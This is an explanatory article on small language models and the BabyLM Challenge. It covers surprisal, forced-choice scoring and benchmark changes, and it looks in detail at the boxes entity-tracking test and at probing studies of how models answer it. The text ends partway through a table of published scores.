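# Entity tracking, reading-time prediction and novel-word inflection as tests of small language models

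## Small language models, word probabilities and the tests applied to them

A language model is a computer program that estimates how probable a piece of text is. Developers build one by training a neural network to predict words in a collection of text, adjusting the network after each error. Small language models learn from far less text, or have far smaller networks, than the systems behind commercial chatbots. Researchers use them to find out how much of a language a model can learn under these limits, and whether it learns as people do.

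Much of this work has tested grammar. Three further tests cover other abilities and draw on cognitive science and psycholinguistics, the study of how people understand and produce language. Entity tracking measures whether a model can work out where things are after a text describes them being moved. Reading-time prediction compares a model's word probabilities with the time people spend reading each word. Novel-word inflection checks whether a model inflects invented words as people would, for example when forming the past tense. The scores on all three tests are based on the probabilities that the model assigns to text.

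### Tokens and surprisal

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words (subwords) or punctuation marks from a fixed list. The standard tokenizer of the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition for models trained on little text, has a list of 16,384 tokens. Meyer (2026), in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, measured an average of 1.23 subwords per word with a tokenizer of this kind on a set of English test sentences.

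At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A next-word model, such as OpenAI's GPT-2, bases these probabilities only on the preceding text. A masked model, such as Google's BERT, is trained to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. This difference matters when comparing models with readers, because a person reading a sentence for the first time has not yet seen how it ends. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bigger is not always better* that the term "language model" originally covered only models that predict from the preceding words.

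Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word in its context. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a word with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and a word that is certain to come next has none.

When a tokenizer splits a word into several pieces, researchers add up the bits for each piece to get a figure for the whole word, for example to compare it with the time a reader spent on that word. Suppose the tokenizer splits "sweetie" into "sweet" and "ie". The model gives "sweet" a probability of 1/4 and then gives "ie", following "sweet", a probability of 1/2. The pieces carry 2 bits and 1 bit, so the word carries 3 bits. A single token with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 would also carry 3 bits.

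### From probabilities to a score

Most tests in this field use forced-choice scoring. The tester takes two or more candidate texts, adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each, and counts the item as right if the correct candidate has the highest total. *Cross-Linguistic Effects in Bilingual Phoneme BabyLMs* (2026) applies this rule with the current BabyLM software. For example, "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks" share their first two words, so only the last word affects the comparison. If "bark" has a surprisal of 5 bits and "barks" has 8, the grammatical sentence is 3 bits less surprising, which makes it eight times as probable.

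The method needs no written answer from the model, so it suits models too weak to follow an instruction. But it counts a win by a hundredth of a bit as much as a win by 3 bits. An extra token can only lower a candidate's total log probability or leave it unchanged, so a long correct answer is at a disadvantage against a short wrong one.

The score expected from guessing also depends on the number of candidates. It is 50% for a pair and 20% for the BabyLM version of entity tracking, which has five candidates. GlobalPIQA, a test of everyday physical know-how, has 103 four-choice and 100 two-choice questions and weights the two groups equally, so guessing would score 37.5% on average. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that a score near 40 means little without that figure.

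Masked models do not build up a sentence from left to right, so they need a different total, usually the pseudo-log-likelihood. Bylinina (2026), in *Augustinian BabyLM*, describes computing it by hiding each token in turn, taking the log-probability of the original token, and adding up the results. A ten-token sentence therefore takes ten predictions.

The total is called "pseudo" because it is not the log-probability of the sentence. The model predicts "ie" with "sweet" in its context and "sweet" with "ie" in its context, so each piece makes the other easier to predict. The totals can rank candidates, but they are not surprisals in the sense above. Meyer explains that, for comparisons with human readers, the BabyLM software instead hides the target word at the end of its context, so that a masked model can use only the earlier words.

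### Two senses of "small"

A model is small in training text if it learned from roughly 10 to 100 million words, and small in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) if it has fewer than about a billion. Wilcox and colleagues distinguish both measures from compute, the amount of calculation used in training.

The BabyLM organisers' GPT-2 baseline copies the design of the smallest GPT-2 model, which OpenAI released in 2019, and has about 98 million parameters. OpenAI trained its model on billions of words of web pages, while the baseline is trained on 10 or 100 million words, so both are small in parameters but only the baseline is small in training text. A network can also be large relative to its training text. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) trained models with 705 million parameters on 10 million words.

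Cognitive scientists care most about the amount of text a model is trained on. Wilcox and colleagues estimate that a child receives 3 to 7 million words of input a year, and up to 100 million by the age of 12. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion tokens.

This gap weakens one of the main uses of language models in linguistics. Some linguists hold that the sentences a child hears fit many possible grammars, and that children reach the right one only because they are born with constraints on what a language can be. If a network without such constraints reached the same grammar, that would show that the data can be enough, though not that children learn this way. But the demonstration fails if the network was trained on thousands of times more sentences than any child hears, perhaps including linguistics textbooks that discuss the examples being tested.

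Even a model trained on only as many words as a child encounters has an advantage over the child, because its text is already divided into units, while a child has to find the words in a stream of sound. The model also has a handicap, because it has nobody to talk to. Wilcox and colleagues judge that the advantage of divided text is too small to undermine the argument, at least for syntax and meaning, though they say the wider question of how human-like the learner must be is still actively debated.

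Psycholinguists also use language models to test surprisal theory, which holds that the effort of processing a word grows in proportion to its surprisal. The models provide the word probabilities needed to calculate surprisal. Surprisals from some smaller models predict reading times better than those from the largest models.

### The BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge began in 2023 as a shared task, a competition in which the organisers supply data and scoring software. Participants train a language model on a limited number of words. According to the challenge's website, its aims are to develop more efficient training methods, obtain better models of human learning, and keep this research within a university budget.

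There are two main English tracks:

- Strict-Small, with at most 10 million words of training text;
- Strict, with at most 100 million words.

The Strict limit is generous compared with Wilcox and colleagues' figures of 3 to 7 million words a year, which add up to 36 to 84 million over twelve years. A child encounters ten million words in about one and a half to three years.

Participants may assemble their own text or use the official corpus. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) list the contents of the 2026 version in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*: 28.4 million words of child-directed speech, 25.5 million from children's stories, 21.8 million from film subtitles, 15.3 million from Simple English Wikipedia, and the rest from adult conversation. They also removed toxic passages after researchers found that models trained on the earlier corpus could produce hate speech. The 2026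 edition added a multilingual track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

The rules do not limit the number of parameters. In 2023 they did not limit the number of training passes either, and the winning team made hundreds of passes over its corpus. Wilcox and colleagues later found that most of the benefit came in the first 20. More training passes also brought higher scores in the 2024 edition.

The BabyLM organisers therefore capped the number of words a model could see in training from 2025. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, set the limit at 100 million words for Strict-Small and 1 billion for Strict, counting repetitions. This allows ten passes over a corpus of the full permitted size. They argued that no child hears the same input dozens or hundreds of times, and that unlimited passes favour groups with more computers. Choshen and colleagues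 kept the cap in 2026 but chose not to limit compute. Compute is harder to count than words, and the submissions probably do not use more of it than a child's brain does.

The caps apply to words separated by spaces, not to tokens, and the two counts can differ widely. Vaira and colleagues got 1.95 tokens per word from the BabyLM corpus and 1.42 from the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The BabyLM figure is higher partly because its text consists of very short pieces, and each piece adds boundary markers.

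Participants must also submit checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They save one after every million words up to 10 million, then one every 10 million up to 100 million. In the Strict track, they also save one every 100 million words up to a billion. Strict-Small therefore has 19 checkpoints and Strict has 28. Charpentier and colleagues ask for them so that researchers can compare how a model learns over time with how a child does.

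### BLiMP and what it leaves out

BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, has been part of the challenge from the start. It has 67 sets of English sentence pairs, each testing one point of grammar, such as subject-verb agreement. The two sentences in a pair differ as little as possible, and only one is acceptable. The model scores a point when it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. In Meyer's comparison, the organisers' GPT-2 baseline scored 65.2% after training on the 10-million-word corpus and 74.7% with 100 million words, where chance is 50%. Charpentier and colleagues found that some 2025 entries came close to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

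BLiMP tests sentences one at a time, so it leaves out most of what connects the sentences in a text. The organisers' BLiMP Supplement adds five sets of pairs on conversation and discourse. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), one set tests whether an answer fits its question. Word meaning is another gap in BLiMP. Bylinina derived a masked model's initial representations of some words from pictures of what they name. Scores on COMPS, which tests knowledge of the properties of things, rose in all nine versions of the model, while BLiMP scores rose in about half of them and fell in the others.

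Models that score higher on BLiMP can be worse at other tasks. Vaira and colleagues trained matched pairs of models on the BabyLM corpus and on *Britannica*. The BabyLM models scored higher on BLiMP in all 20 comparisons, but the *Britannica* models scored higher on entity tracking in 18 of the 20. The entity-tracking gap varied considerably in size between training runs, so its direction is more reliable than its size.

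Comparing models with people is also difficult. *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026) objects that BLiMP's templates often produce odd or implausible sentences, and that this oddness interacts with grammaticality in its effect on human judgements. It also notes that there are no equivalent data from children, a serious gap for a competition about learning from a child-sized amount of data.

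### The tests added in 2025 and the 2026 list

In 2025 the BabyLM organisers added tests of what they call human likeness and of abilities that BLiMP does not cover. Charpentier and colleagues say the aims were to connect a model's behaviour with human language processing, as reading-time prediction does, and to see whether a model generalises as people do in reasoning and word formation. They left out tasks that a model could not reasonably learn from the challenge's training text.

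The new tests are zero-shot, meaning the model gets no training on the task and no worked examples. Large models can often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. The organisers looked into replacing some older tests that require fine-tuning (extra training on each task) with prompts, but concluded that models trained on so little data do not learn reliably from prompts.

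Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research showing that in-context learning depends on induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeat what followed it. These heads form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. At 1.95 tokens per word, a Strict model at its exposure limit has processed just under 2 billion tokens, and a Strict-Small model about 200 million. So the organisers kept fine-tuning for the older tests. For entity tracking, they replaced the original format, in which the model writes out an answer, with a forced choice.

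In each edition, the organisers keep some tests hidden until shortly before the deadline so that nobody can tune a model to them. The table compares the two editions.

| Test | What it measures | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Grammatical against ungrammatical sentences | Yes | Yes |
| BLiMP Supplement | Conversation and discourse | Yes | Yes |
| EWoK | Basic knowledge of the world | Yes | Yes |
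| (Super)GLUE, seven tasks | Language understanding after fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Entity tracking | Contents of boxes after a series of changes | New | Yes |
| COMPS | Properties of things, including invented ones | New, hidden | Yes |
| Reading | Fit between surprisal and reading times | New | Yes |
| Age of acquisition | Order of word learning against children's | New, hidden | Yes |
| Past-tense wug test | Past tense of invented verbs | New, hidden | No |
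| Adjective wug test | Nouns from invented adjectives | New | No |
| GlobalPIQA | Everyday physical know-how | No | New, hidden |

The 2026 column relies on two participants' accounts, one by Meyer and one by Yang and colleagues. They agree that entity tracking and reading remain and that both wug tests were removed. The organisers have not explained the removal in their main announcements. Choshen and colleagues published the call for papers before the test list existed, and the BabyLM Challenge guidelines also leave the final selection to the later release of the scoring software. The 2026 human-likeness score is therefore the average of the reading and age-of-acquisition results, while entity tracking counts towards the separate average for language tasks.

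## The boxes test of entity tracking

Entity tracking means following what happens to the things a text mentions. A cook reading a recipe does this when they realise at step four that the flour from step one is now part of the batter. The boxes test simplifies the problem to objects in numbered boxes. A text lists what each box holds and then describes objects being added, removed or moved between boxes. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains". It writes out the answer in the original test, but not in the BabyLM version.

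Kim and Schuster (2023) designed the boxes test for *Entity Tracking in Language Models* after finding that a system could do well on an earlier test with hardly any entity tracking.

### The beaker study

The earlier test, from Li, Nye and Andreas's *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), used two language models, BART and T5, and a dataset called Alchemy. Each Alchemy text gives the starting contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid, followed by a series of human-written instructions for pouring, draining and mixing the liquids.

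Li and colleagues tested whether a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, carry information about the beakers' contents. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to use these activations to predict the colour and amount of liquid in each beaker after each instruction. If the probe also works on new texts, the activations must carry that information. The probe got all the facts about a beaker right in 75.0% of cases with BART and 75.5% with T5. Li and colleagues concluded that both models represent, at least approximately, how a situation changes over the course of a text.

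Kim and Schuster then checked which beakers the probe had predicted correctly. Each instruction changes at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% still had their starting contents when probed. A rule that always repeats the starting contents would score the same 62.7%. Li and colleagues had already reported this figure, along with a score of 64.9% for a probe on a network with random weights. Another 24.9% of the beakers had held liquid at the start and were now empty. For many of these, a single instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" is enough to show that the beaker is empty, whatever happened before it.

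Together these two groups make up 87.6% of the items. The other 12.4% are non-trivial, meaning a system cannot copy the answer from the initial description or get it from a single word. The probe scored 86.8% on the trivial items and 3.1% on the non-trivial ones. A rule that assumed no change unless an instruction emptied the beaker could in principle have scored up to 87.6% overall, more than the probe.

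The 3.1% does not prove that BART and T5 are unable to track anything. Alchemy also requires arithmetic and knowledge of how colours mix (red and green liquid make brown), so a model could fail the task while tracking the beakers perfectly. Kim and Schuster concluded only that the 2021 results do not settle the question.

They made similar objections to the other two experiments in the 2021 paper. One used TextWorld, a text adventure generator, and the probe reached 96.9%. But many facts in these games rarely or never vary, and always giving the most common answer from the training data scores 88.5%. In the other experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the activations for one beaker with activations from a text in which an instruction drained that beaker. The model's predictions for the next instruction then tended to fit an empty beaker. But the beaker was empty in every such case, so the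 word "drain" alone could explain the effect.

The 2022 thesis *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* describes researchers as divided over whether pretrained language models track entities, and cites work in which even models the size of GPT-3 struggled.

### Four requirements and a dataset

Kim and Schuster set four requirements for a test of entity tracking:

1. The states in question should not resemble those that are common in a model's training text. Eggs often end up in a bowl, so a model could guess as much without using the recipe.
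2. No single word or phrase should give the answer away, as "drain" does.
3. If the model sees examples of the task beforehand, they should share few words with the test items.
4. If the model sees examples, it should not be able to solve a test item by reusing an earlier answer with new nouns in the slots.

Collections of real recipes or science texts cannot guarantee all this, so Kim and Schuster generated their texts with a program. The program uses seven boxes, which hold at most three objects each, and a list of 100 fairly common nouns for things that fit in a box, such as "book", "rock" and "brain". It fills the boxes at random and then applies 12 random operations, each of which must be possible at that point. An operation puts new objects into a box, removes objects from a box, or moves objects between boxes. The dataset has 2,200 scenarios, each made up of a starting state and its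 12 operations.

The tester asks about all seven boxes at the start and again after each operation. This gives 7 × 13 = 91 questions per scenario and 200,200 in total.

The test meets the first requirement because nothing in ordinary text makes a book more likely to be in Box 3 than in Box 5. It meets the second because the program has no instruction that empties a box without naming the objects in it. To keep words from overlapping, Kim and Schuster wrote a second version with different objects and phrasing, in which "Remove the car from Box 1" becomes "Take the furby out of Container A". To address slot-filling, they recorded how many objects each box held at the start, as a pattern such as 2111111, and made sure that no test scenario began with a description that differed from a training scenario's only in the names of the objects.

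They also wrote two harder versions. One includes instructions such as "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6", which do not name the objects. The other has objects that differ only by an adjective, such as a red guitar and a blue one. If Box 2 holds only the blue guitar, the text may call it "the guitar", so the model has to know what was in Box 2 to tell which guitar moved.

### An example with three boxes

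Suppose that Box 0 contains the book and the key, Box 1 contains the apple, and Box 2 contains the hat. Three operations follow:

- Put the bell into Box 1.
- Remove the key from Box 0.
- Move the apple from Box 1 to Box 2.

The table gives the correct answer for each box at each stage.

| Stage | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | book, key (trivial) | apple (trivial) | hat (trivial) |
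| After Put | book, key (trivial) | apple, bell (non-trivial) | hat (trivial) |
| After Remove | book (non-trivial) | apple, bell (non-trivial) | hat (trivial) |
| After Move | book (non-trivial) | bell (non-trivial) | hat, apple (non-trivial) |

Six of the 12 questions are trivial because the box still has its starting contents, so copying the first sentence gives the right answer. The question about Box 1 at the end is the hardest. A model that copies the starting list will answer "the apple". A model can learn from the last sentence about Box 1 that the apple has left, but not what remains. To answer "the bell", it must combine the starting list with two of the operations.

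A box can also change and then return to its starting state. If the next two operations moved the apple back to Box 1 and removed the bell, Box 1 would again hold only the apple. A model could then answer correctly by copying the starting list, even after four operations on the box. Kim and Schuster therefore reported separate results for boxes that matched their starting state and boxes that did not.

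### The random baseline and the number of operations

An answer counts as correct only if it names every object in the box and no others. The order of the objects and the use of "the" do not matter.

To show what score a model could get by guessing sensibly, Kim and Schuster used a baseline that randomly picks zero to three objects from those that appear in the same clause as the box in question. For Box 1 at the end of the example, those objects are the apple and the bell, so the baseline has four possible answers: nothing, the apple, the bell, or both. Picking up to three of all five objects in the text would allow 26 answers, so the baseline is much harder to beat than blind guessing. A model that beats it has done more than find the sentences about the right box and list some of the objects in them.

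Kim and Schuster reported accuracy by the number of operations that had affected the box, and gave no overall average. Questions get harder as more operations affect the box. Each operation changes at most two of the seven boxes, so the dataset has many more questions about boxes that changed a few times than about boxes that changed often, and an average would mostly reflect the easy questions.

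Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) show the problem in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*. The paper compares Meta's Llama 7B with FLoat, a version of the same model with extra training on arithmetic. Its figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Questions | Llama 7B | FLoat 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 28.67 | 27.55 |
| No operations on the box | 97.93 | 89.33 |
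| One or more operations | 4.34 | 5.85 |

Llama has the higher average, at nearly 29%, but that came almost entirely from copying. FLoat did slightly better on the questions that require tracking, although neither model beat the random baseline on them.

### Results from 2023

In early 2023 Kim and Schuster tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was trained mainly on ordinary text. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 on text and code, then tuned it with human feedback. Flan-T5 was a version of T5 with extra training on a large collection of tasks and instructions. They tested it at 250 million and 3 billion parameters. The smaller version has few parameters, but its training text was not small. Each prompt contained an instruction and two worked examples.

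Only GPT-3.5 consistently beat the random baseline on boxes whose contents had changed. Its accuracy fell as the number of operations grew, but it still gave the complete contents of a box in more than 25% of cases after seven operations. Both Flan-T5 models mostly repeated the starting contents, so they were almost always right when nothing had changed and almost always wrong when something had. GPT-3 also tended to repeat the starting contents, but did so less accurately after more operations.

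GPT-3.5 could have answered by learning the format from the two worked examples and filling in the slots. To check, Kim and Schuster gave it examples in the "Container A" wording and test items in the "Box 1" wording. Accuracy dropped a little for boxes with more than two operations, but the model still got many answers right. It also beat the baseline on the two harder versions, though its lead shrank quickly as the number of operations grew. GPT-4, which came out while they were finishing the work, did considerably better on all versions but showed the same decline.

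In a second experiment they trained T5 directly on the boxes task to see whether a smaller model could learn it. The result depended on how closely the training texts resembled the test:

- With training texts in the same format as the test, T5 was almost perfect.
- With different objects in training, accuracy was only slightly lower.
- With at most two operations per training text, T5 was still right in more than 45% of cases on longer sequences.
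- With different wording in training, accuracy fell sharply but stayed above the random baseline.
- With different wording and at most two operations, T5 did no better than the baseline.

A T5 network with random starting weights did not learn the task from the same texts and almost always answered that the box was empty. T5 therefore needed its pretraining on ordinary text to learn the task, even though T5-type models showed no tracking without being trained on it. As Kim and Schuster note, the sharp drop in performance with new wording makes it unclear how much of what T5 learned would carry over to ordinary writing.

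They also considered whether the test is fair, since hardly anyone could remember the contents of seven boxes through 12 changes. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind all these models, has access to the whole text while it answers, so it should be compared with a person who can reread the page. They found the task easy themselves when they could reread the text, although they ran no formal study with human participants.

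### Training on computer code

GPT-3.5 differed from GPT-3 in being trained on code and tuned with human feedback. Kim and Schuster compared six models from the two families to separate these factors. GPT-3 models with human feedback but no code did poorly, while a GPT-3.5 model with code but no human feedback did well. They suggested that code gives a model more practice at tracking entities, because understanding a program requires keeping track of the values of its variables.

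OpenAI had published little about how these models were trained, so the comparison was weak evidence. In 2024 Kim and colleagues repeated it with pairs of open models, each pair being a base model and a version that its developer had trained further on code. They used the same boxes and the same two worked examples, and restricted the output to the required format because smaller models often departed from it.

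Code training clearly helped Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters and DeepSeek at 7 billion. It helped Llama 2 at 7 billion and Google's Gemma at 8 billion only slightly. When a question involved any operations on the box, Llama 2 7B did not beat the random baseline with or without code training. Gemma fell to the baseline after two operations. The amount of code may explain part of the difference between DeepSeek and Llama 2 at 7 billion parameters, since DeepSeek's code model was trained on 2 trillion additional tokens and Code Llama on 500 billion.

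Extra training on mathematics did not consistently improve results. The 34-billion-parameter Llemma, which is Code Llama with further mathematical training, scored 47.86% on questions with at least one operation, compared with 45.46% for Code Llama. Tuning models to follow instructions helped base models but had mixed effects on models already trained on code. The best score on these questions, 64.9%, came from a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama tuned this way.

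The study had no control models trained on the same amount of additional ordinary text, so some of the gain attributed to code could come from longer training of any kind. The mathematics models are an imperfect substitute because they had much less additional data, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and several had already been trained on code.

These results all come from models that are now several generations old. The idea that entity tracking requires a very large model or training on a lot of code has weakened. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that much smaller models can track entities when the test uses stories.

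### Why naming the objects makes the test easier

A boxes question is harder when the operations don't name the objects. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. The apple is in box A and box B is empty. Someone moves the contents of A to B, puts the book into A, and then moves the contents of B to A. Box A now holds the book and the apple, but none of the operations mentions the apple. To follow the last move, a reader must know what B held at that moment, which depends on what A held earlier.

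A transformer processes text in a stack of layers, each of which can combine information from different places in the text. Fagnou and colleagues proved a lower limit on the number of layers needed to follow a chain of this kind, assuming that a layer can link a state only to the states it directly depends on. The first layer then covers one step back, and each further layer roughly doubles the distance. A chain of n changes therefore requires at least log₂(n + 1) layers, rounded up. The apple example, with two changes, requires at least two layers, and a chain of 15 changes requires at least four.

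They tested the limit on lists of numbers in which each entry pointed to an earlier one, with chains of up to 15 steps. A one-layer model got 49.9% right, a two-layer model 77.6% and a three-layer model 90.9%. Models needed four to five layers to reach 100%, which fits the theorem.

In the basic boxes test, an instruction such as "Move the apple from Box 1 to Box 2" names the object, so its meaning does not depend on any earlier sentence. A model can therefore locate the apple by finding the last sentence that mentions it, without following the changes in order. Research published in 2026 on the models' internal workings indicates that they do answer in this unordered way.

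### How models arrive at the answer

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, examined Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B (the number before the "B" is the size in billions of parameters). They reworded the starting description from "Box 0 contains the apple" to "The apple is in Box 0", so that a model could not answer by repeating whatever followed the same words earlier.

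They wanted to know when a model works out the contents of the boxes. It could keep a running record of all seven while processing the text. Alternatively, it could compute the contents of a single box once the question names it. Each possibility predicts different activations at the last word before the answer, the "the" in "Box 1 contains the". Tang and colleagues trained two sets of probes on the activations at that word, with one probe in each set for each of the 100 objects:

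- A global probe predicts where its object is, with eight possible answers: one of the seven boxes or nowhere. Guessing would be right about 12% of the time.
- A local probe predicts whether its object is in the box that the question names. Guessing would be right half the time.

In the three-box example, the question about Box 1 comes after the Move, so for the hat, the global probe should output "Box 2" and the local probe should output "no". Both kinds of probe should work if the model keeps a running record, but only the local probes should work if it computes only the answer to the question.

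Each text leaves out most of the 100 objects, so a probe could score highly by always answering "nowhere" or "no". Tang and colleagues therefore also calculated accuracy for only the objects that the text mentions. They call this non-trivial accuracy, a looser use of the term than Kim and Schuster's, because a mentioned object may never have moved. In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes stayed below 0.3 on this measure in every layer, while the local probes reached nearly 0.9. Llama-3.1-70B showed a similar contrast.

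Tang and colleagues concluded that the models keep no running record of each box's contents and gather the relevant information only when the question names the box. They tested two alternatives. A model might store a box's contents at each operation and look them up later, so they placed probes at the box number in each operation. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes found only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they reported were there. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 51% and 15%. A model might instead work through the operations in order across its layers once it reaches the question. The box's earlier contents should then be readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but they were not.

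These probes detect only information that a simple linear classifier can read, so they would miss a record in a more complicated form. The figure of 0.9 also overstates how precise the local probes were. In CodeLlama-13B, they found 63% of the objects in the box, and 57% of the objects they reported were correct.

### The remove tag

Tang and colleagues next studied the operations one at a time. For Put, they traced the path through the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Heads in the early layers attach a marker to the box number that records where the neighbouring object is in the text. When the question names Box 1, other heads read the marker from the earlier mention of Box 1 and use it to find and copy the object. The model uses much of the same mechanism for the starting description and the Put sentences.

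Remove works differently. Tang and colleagues first measured how a Remove sentence changed the score CodeLlama-13B gave each object as the next word. Most objects in the text scored higher after the sentence, but the removed object gained much less than the others, so it fell in the ranking. It also fell, but less, when the sentence removed it from a box other than the one in the question.

This suggested that the model marks the object itself as removed, regardless of the box. Tang and colleagues trained further probes to tell whether an object was in a box, had been removed from it, or had never been there. The probes could do this both at the object's name and at the box number in the Remove sentence. To find out which of the two the model uses, they erased the signal in one place at a time. Erasing it at the object's name in an early layer made the model list the removed object again,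 but erasing it at the box number did not.

They call this signal a "remove tag". In the three-box example, the key's tag amounts to "removed" and doesn't link the key to Box 0. The models also have a signal at the box number that links object and box, but it fades as more sentences follow, while the signal at the object's name stays steady. A Move sentence leaves a remove tag on the object and a separate signal at the number of the receiving box.

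Code training probably doesn't cause the drop in rank after removal from an unrelated box, since the drop also appeared in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which Tang and colleagues list as models without code pretraining. It did not appear in Llama-2-7B.

### New items that the tag predicts models will fail

In the original dataset, an object-wide tag always gives the right result for a removal because each object appears only once. If the key leaves Box 0, it cannot be in any other box. Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of item in which this no longer holds, with 300 texts of each kind. The table gives the share of texts in which the model wrongly treated the object as gone from every box. The examples use the three boxes above.

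| Item type | Example | Correct answer | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box that does not hold the object | The hat is in Box 2. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 2? | The hat | 84% | 49% |
| Same kind of object in two boxes | Box 0 and Box 2 each hold a key. Remove the key from Box 0. What is in Box 2? | The key | 56% | 27% |
| Object removed and put back | Remove the apple from Box 1. Put the apple into Box 0. What is in Box 0? | The apple, with anything already there | 62% | 1% |

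The smaller model failed more than half the time on all three types, as expected from the tag. Erasing the tag in a single layer brought the object back in 66% of its failures with the impossible removal and 73% of those with duplicate objects, which is good evidence that the tag causes these errors. For objects that the text had put back, erasing the tag worked in only 24% of cases, probably because the model also has to get the order of the two operations right.

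The larger model's results are harder to explain with the tag alone. It almost never failed to list an object that had been put back, so it must have some way of giving the later sentence priority. It still failed on about half the impossible removals, but these are the least convincing test items. A person told to remove a hat from a box that does not contain it might assume that the box number was a mistake and take the hat out of Box 2. Without human answers, it is hard to tell how many of these responses are real errors. The items with duplicate objects do not have this ambiguity, and the 70-billion-parameter model failed on 27% of them.

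### What a correct answer establishes

A model that correctly answers a non-trivial question on the original test cannot simply be copying the starting list, because that list is wrong for the box in question. If it beats the random baseline over many such questions, it is also doing more than choosing objects from sentences about the right box. Success on the version with different wording makes it unlikely that the model is filling slots in a pattern it has just seen. GPT-3.5 passed all these checks in 2023, and the new items do not invalidate that result.

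Correct answers on the boxes test do not show that a model has tied each removal to a particular box. On every valid removal in the original dataset, the rule "leave out any object that someone has removed" gives the same answer as "leave out any object that someone has removed from this box", so even a perfect score on those questions could not distinguish the two. Correct answers also do not show that a model works through the operations in order or keeps a record of every box.

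Whether the definition of entity tracking should require a running record is debatable. A person with the page in front of them could wait for the question and then work out the answer from the sentences about Box 1, which would be a good method if they combined the sentences correctly. Tang and colleagues point out that a running record would have the advantage of making the contents of any box available at once. But for judging whether a model understands what happened to the objects, ignoring which box an object is removed from is a more serious fault than lacking a running record, because it leads to wrong answers.

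Wrong answers also need careful interpretation, because an answer counts as correct only if it lists the box's full contents. After a single Put, CodeLlama-13B listed the full contents 19% of the time, but the first object it named was right 91% of the time. It usually listed either the box's original contents or what the Put sentence had added, and rarely both. It also had trouble saying that a box was empty, and its accuracy on boxes with one change rose from 5.1% to 12.6% when Tang and colleagues excluded empty boxes.

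Accuracy also depends on the prompt. On questions with one relevant operation, Llama-3.1-70B answered 28.8% correctly when it only had to continue the text, and 91.3% when the prompt included two worked examples. With the same two examples, it answered 57.3% of questions with seven relevant operations correctly. Tang and colleagues mostly studied the models' internals using prompts without worked examples, and they found signs that adding examples can change how a model handles a removal.

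Kim and Schuster's version with "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6" would be a natural next test of the remove tag, because the instruction contains no object name for the tag to attach to. Tang and colleagues' datasets contain no such instructions, and it is still unknown how a model that relies on these tags would handle them.

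## Entity tracking in small models

In the BabyLM version of the boxes test, a model chooses among five complete answers instead of writing out everything a box holds. This makes it possible to test very small models. It also lets a model that tracks nothing score well above the 20% expected from guessing, as two participants in the challenge showed in 2026.

### The five answers

For each question, Charpentier and colleagues built one correct answer and four wrong ones. They made the wrong answers by copying what the box had held earlier, copying the contents of an adjacent box, using the result of the latest operation, or randomly swapping, adding and removing objects.

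The three-box example ended when someone moved the apple out of Box 1, which also held the bell, and into Box 2, which held the hat. The five ways to complete "Box 1 contains" could be:

| Answer | Origin |
|---|---|
| the bell | Correct |
| the apple and the bell | Earlier contents of Box 1 |
| the hat and the apple | Contents of Box 2 |
| the apple | Object in the latest operation |
| the bell and the book | Random edit |

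The wrong answers match plausible mistakes. A model that uses only the last sentence will tend to choose "the apple", and one that confuses the boxes may choose "the hat and the apple".

Choosing from a list of answers also makes partial knowledge more useful than in the original test. A model that has registered only that the apple is no longer in Box 1 can rule out three of the five answers and has a 50% chance of picking the right one from the other two. In the original test, it would have to produce "the bell" and nothing else. Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable.

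The most detailed account of the items comes from *bind evolution*, a research log that a BabyLM participant published in 2026 under the account name SecludedCorner. It reports 9,483 items in three groups, which correspond to Kim and Schuster's basic version and their two harder ones. Each question involves zero to five operations.

### Published scores

The table shows some of the scores that participants and organisers have published. All of these models are small in training text.

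| Model | Type | Entity tracking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, organisers' baseline, 10 million words | Mainly masked | 40.0 |
| Edman and Fraser's winning entry, 10 million words | Masked | 44.2 |
| Organisers' baseline for the interaction track | Next-word | 28.06 |
| Best dialogue model by Padovani and colleagues | Next-word | 36.03 |
| SecludedCorner's standard transformer, 10 million words | Next-word | 27.82 |

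GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 challenge, learns to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. The interaction track, new in 2025, let a model learn from a larger model's feedback.

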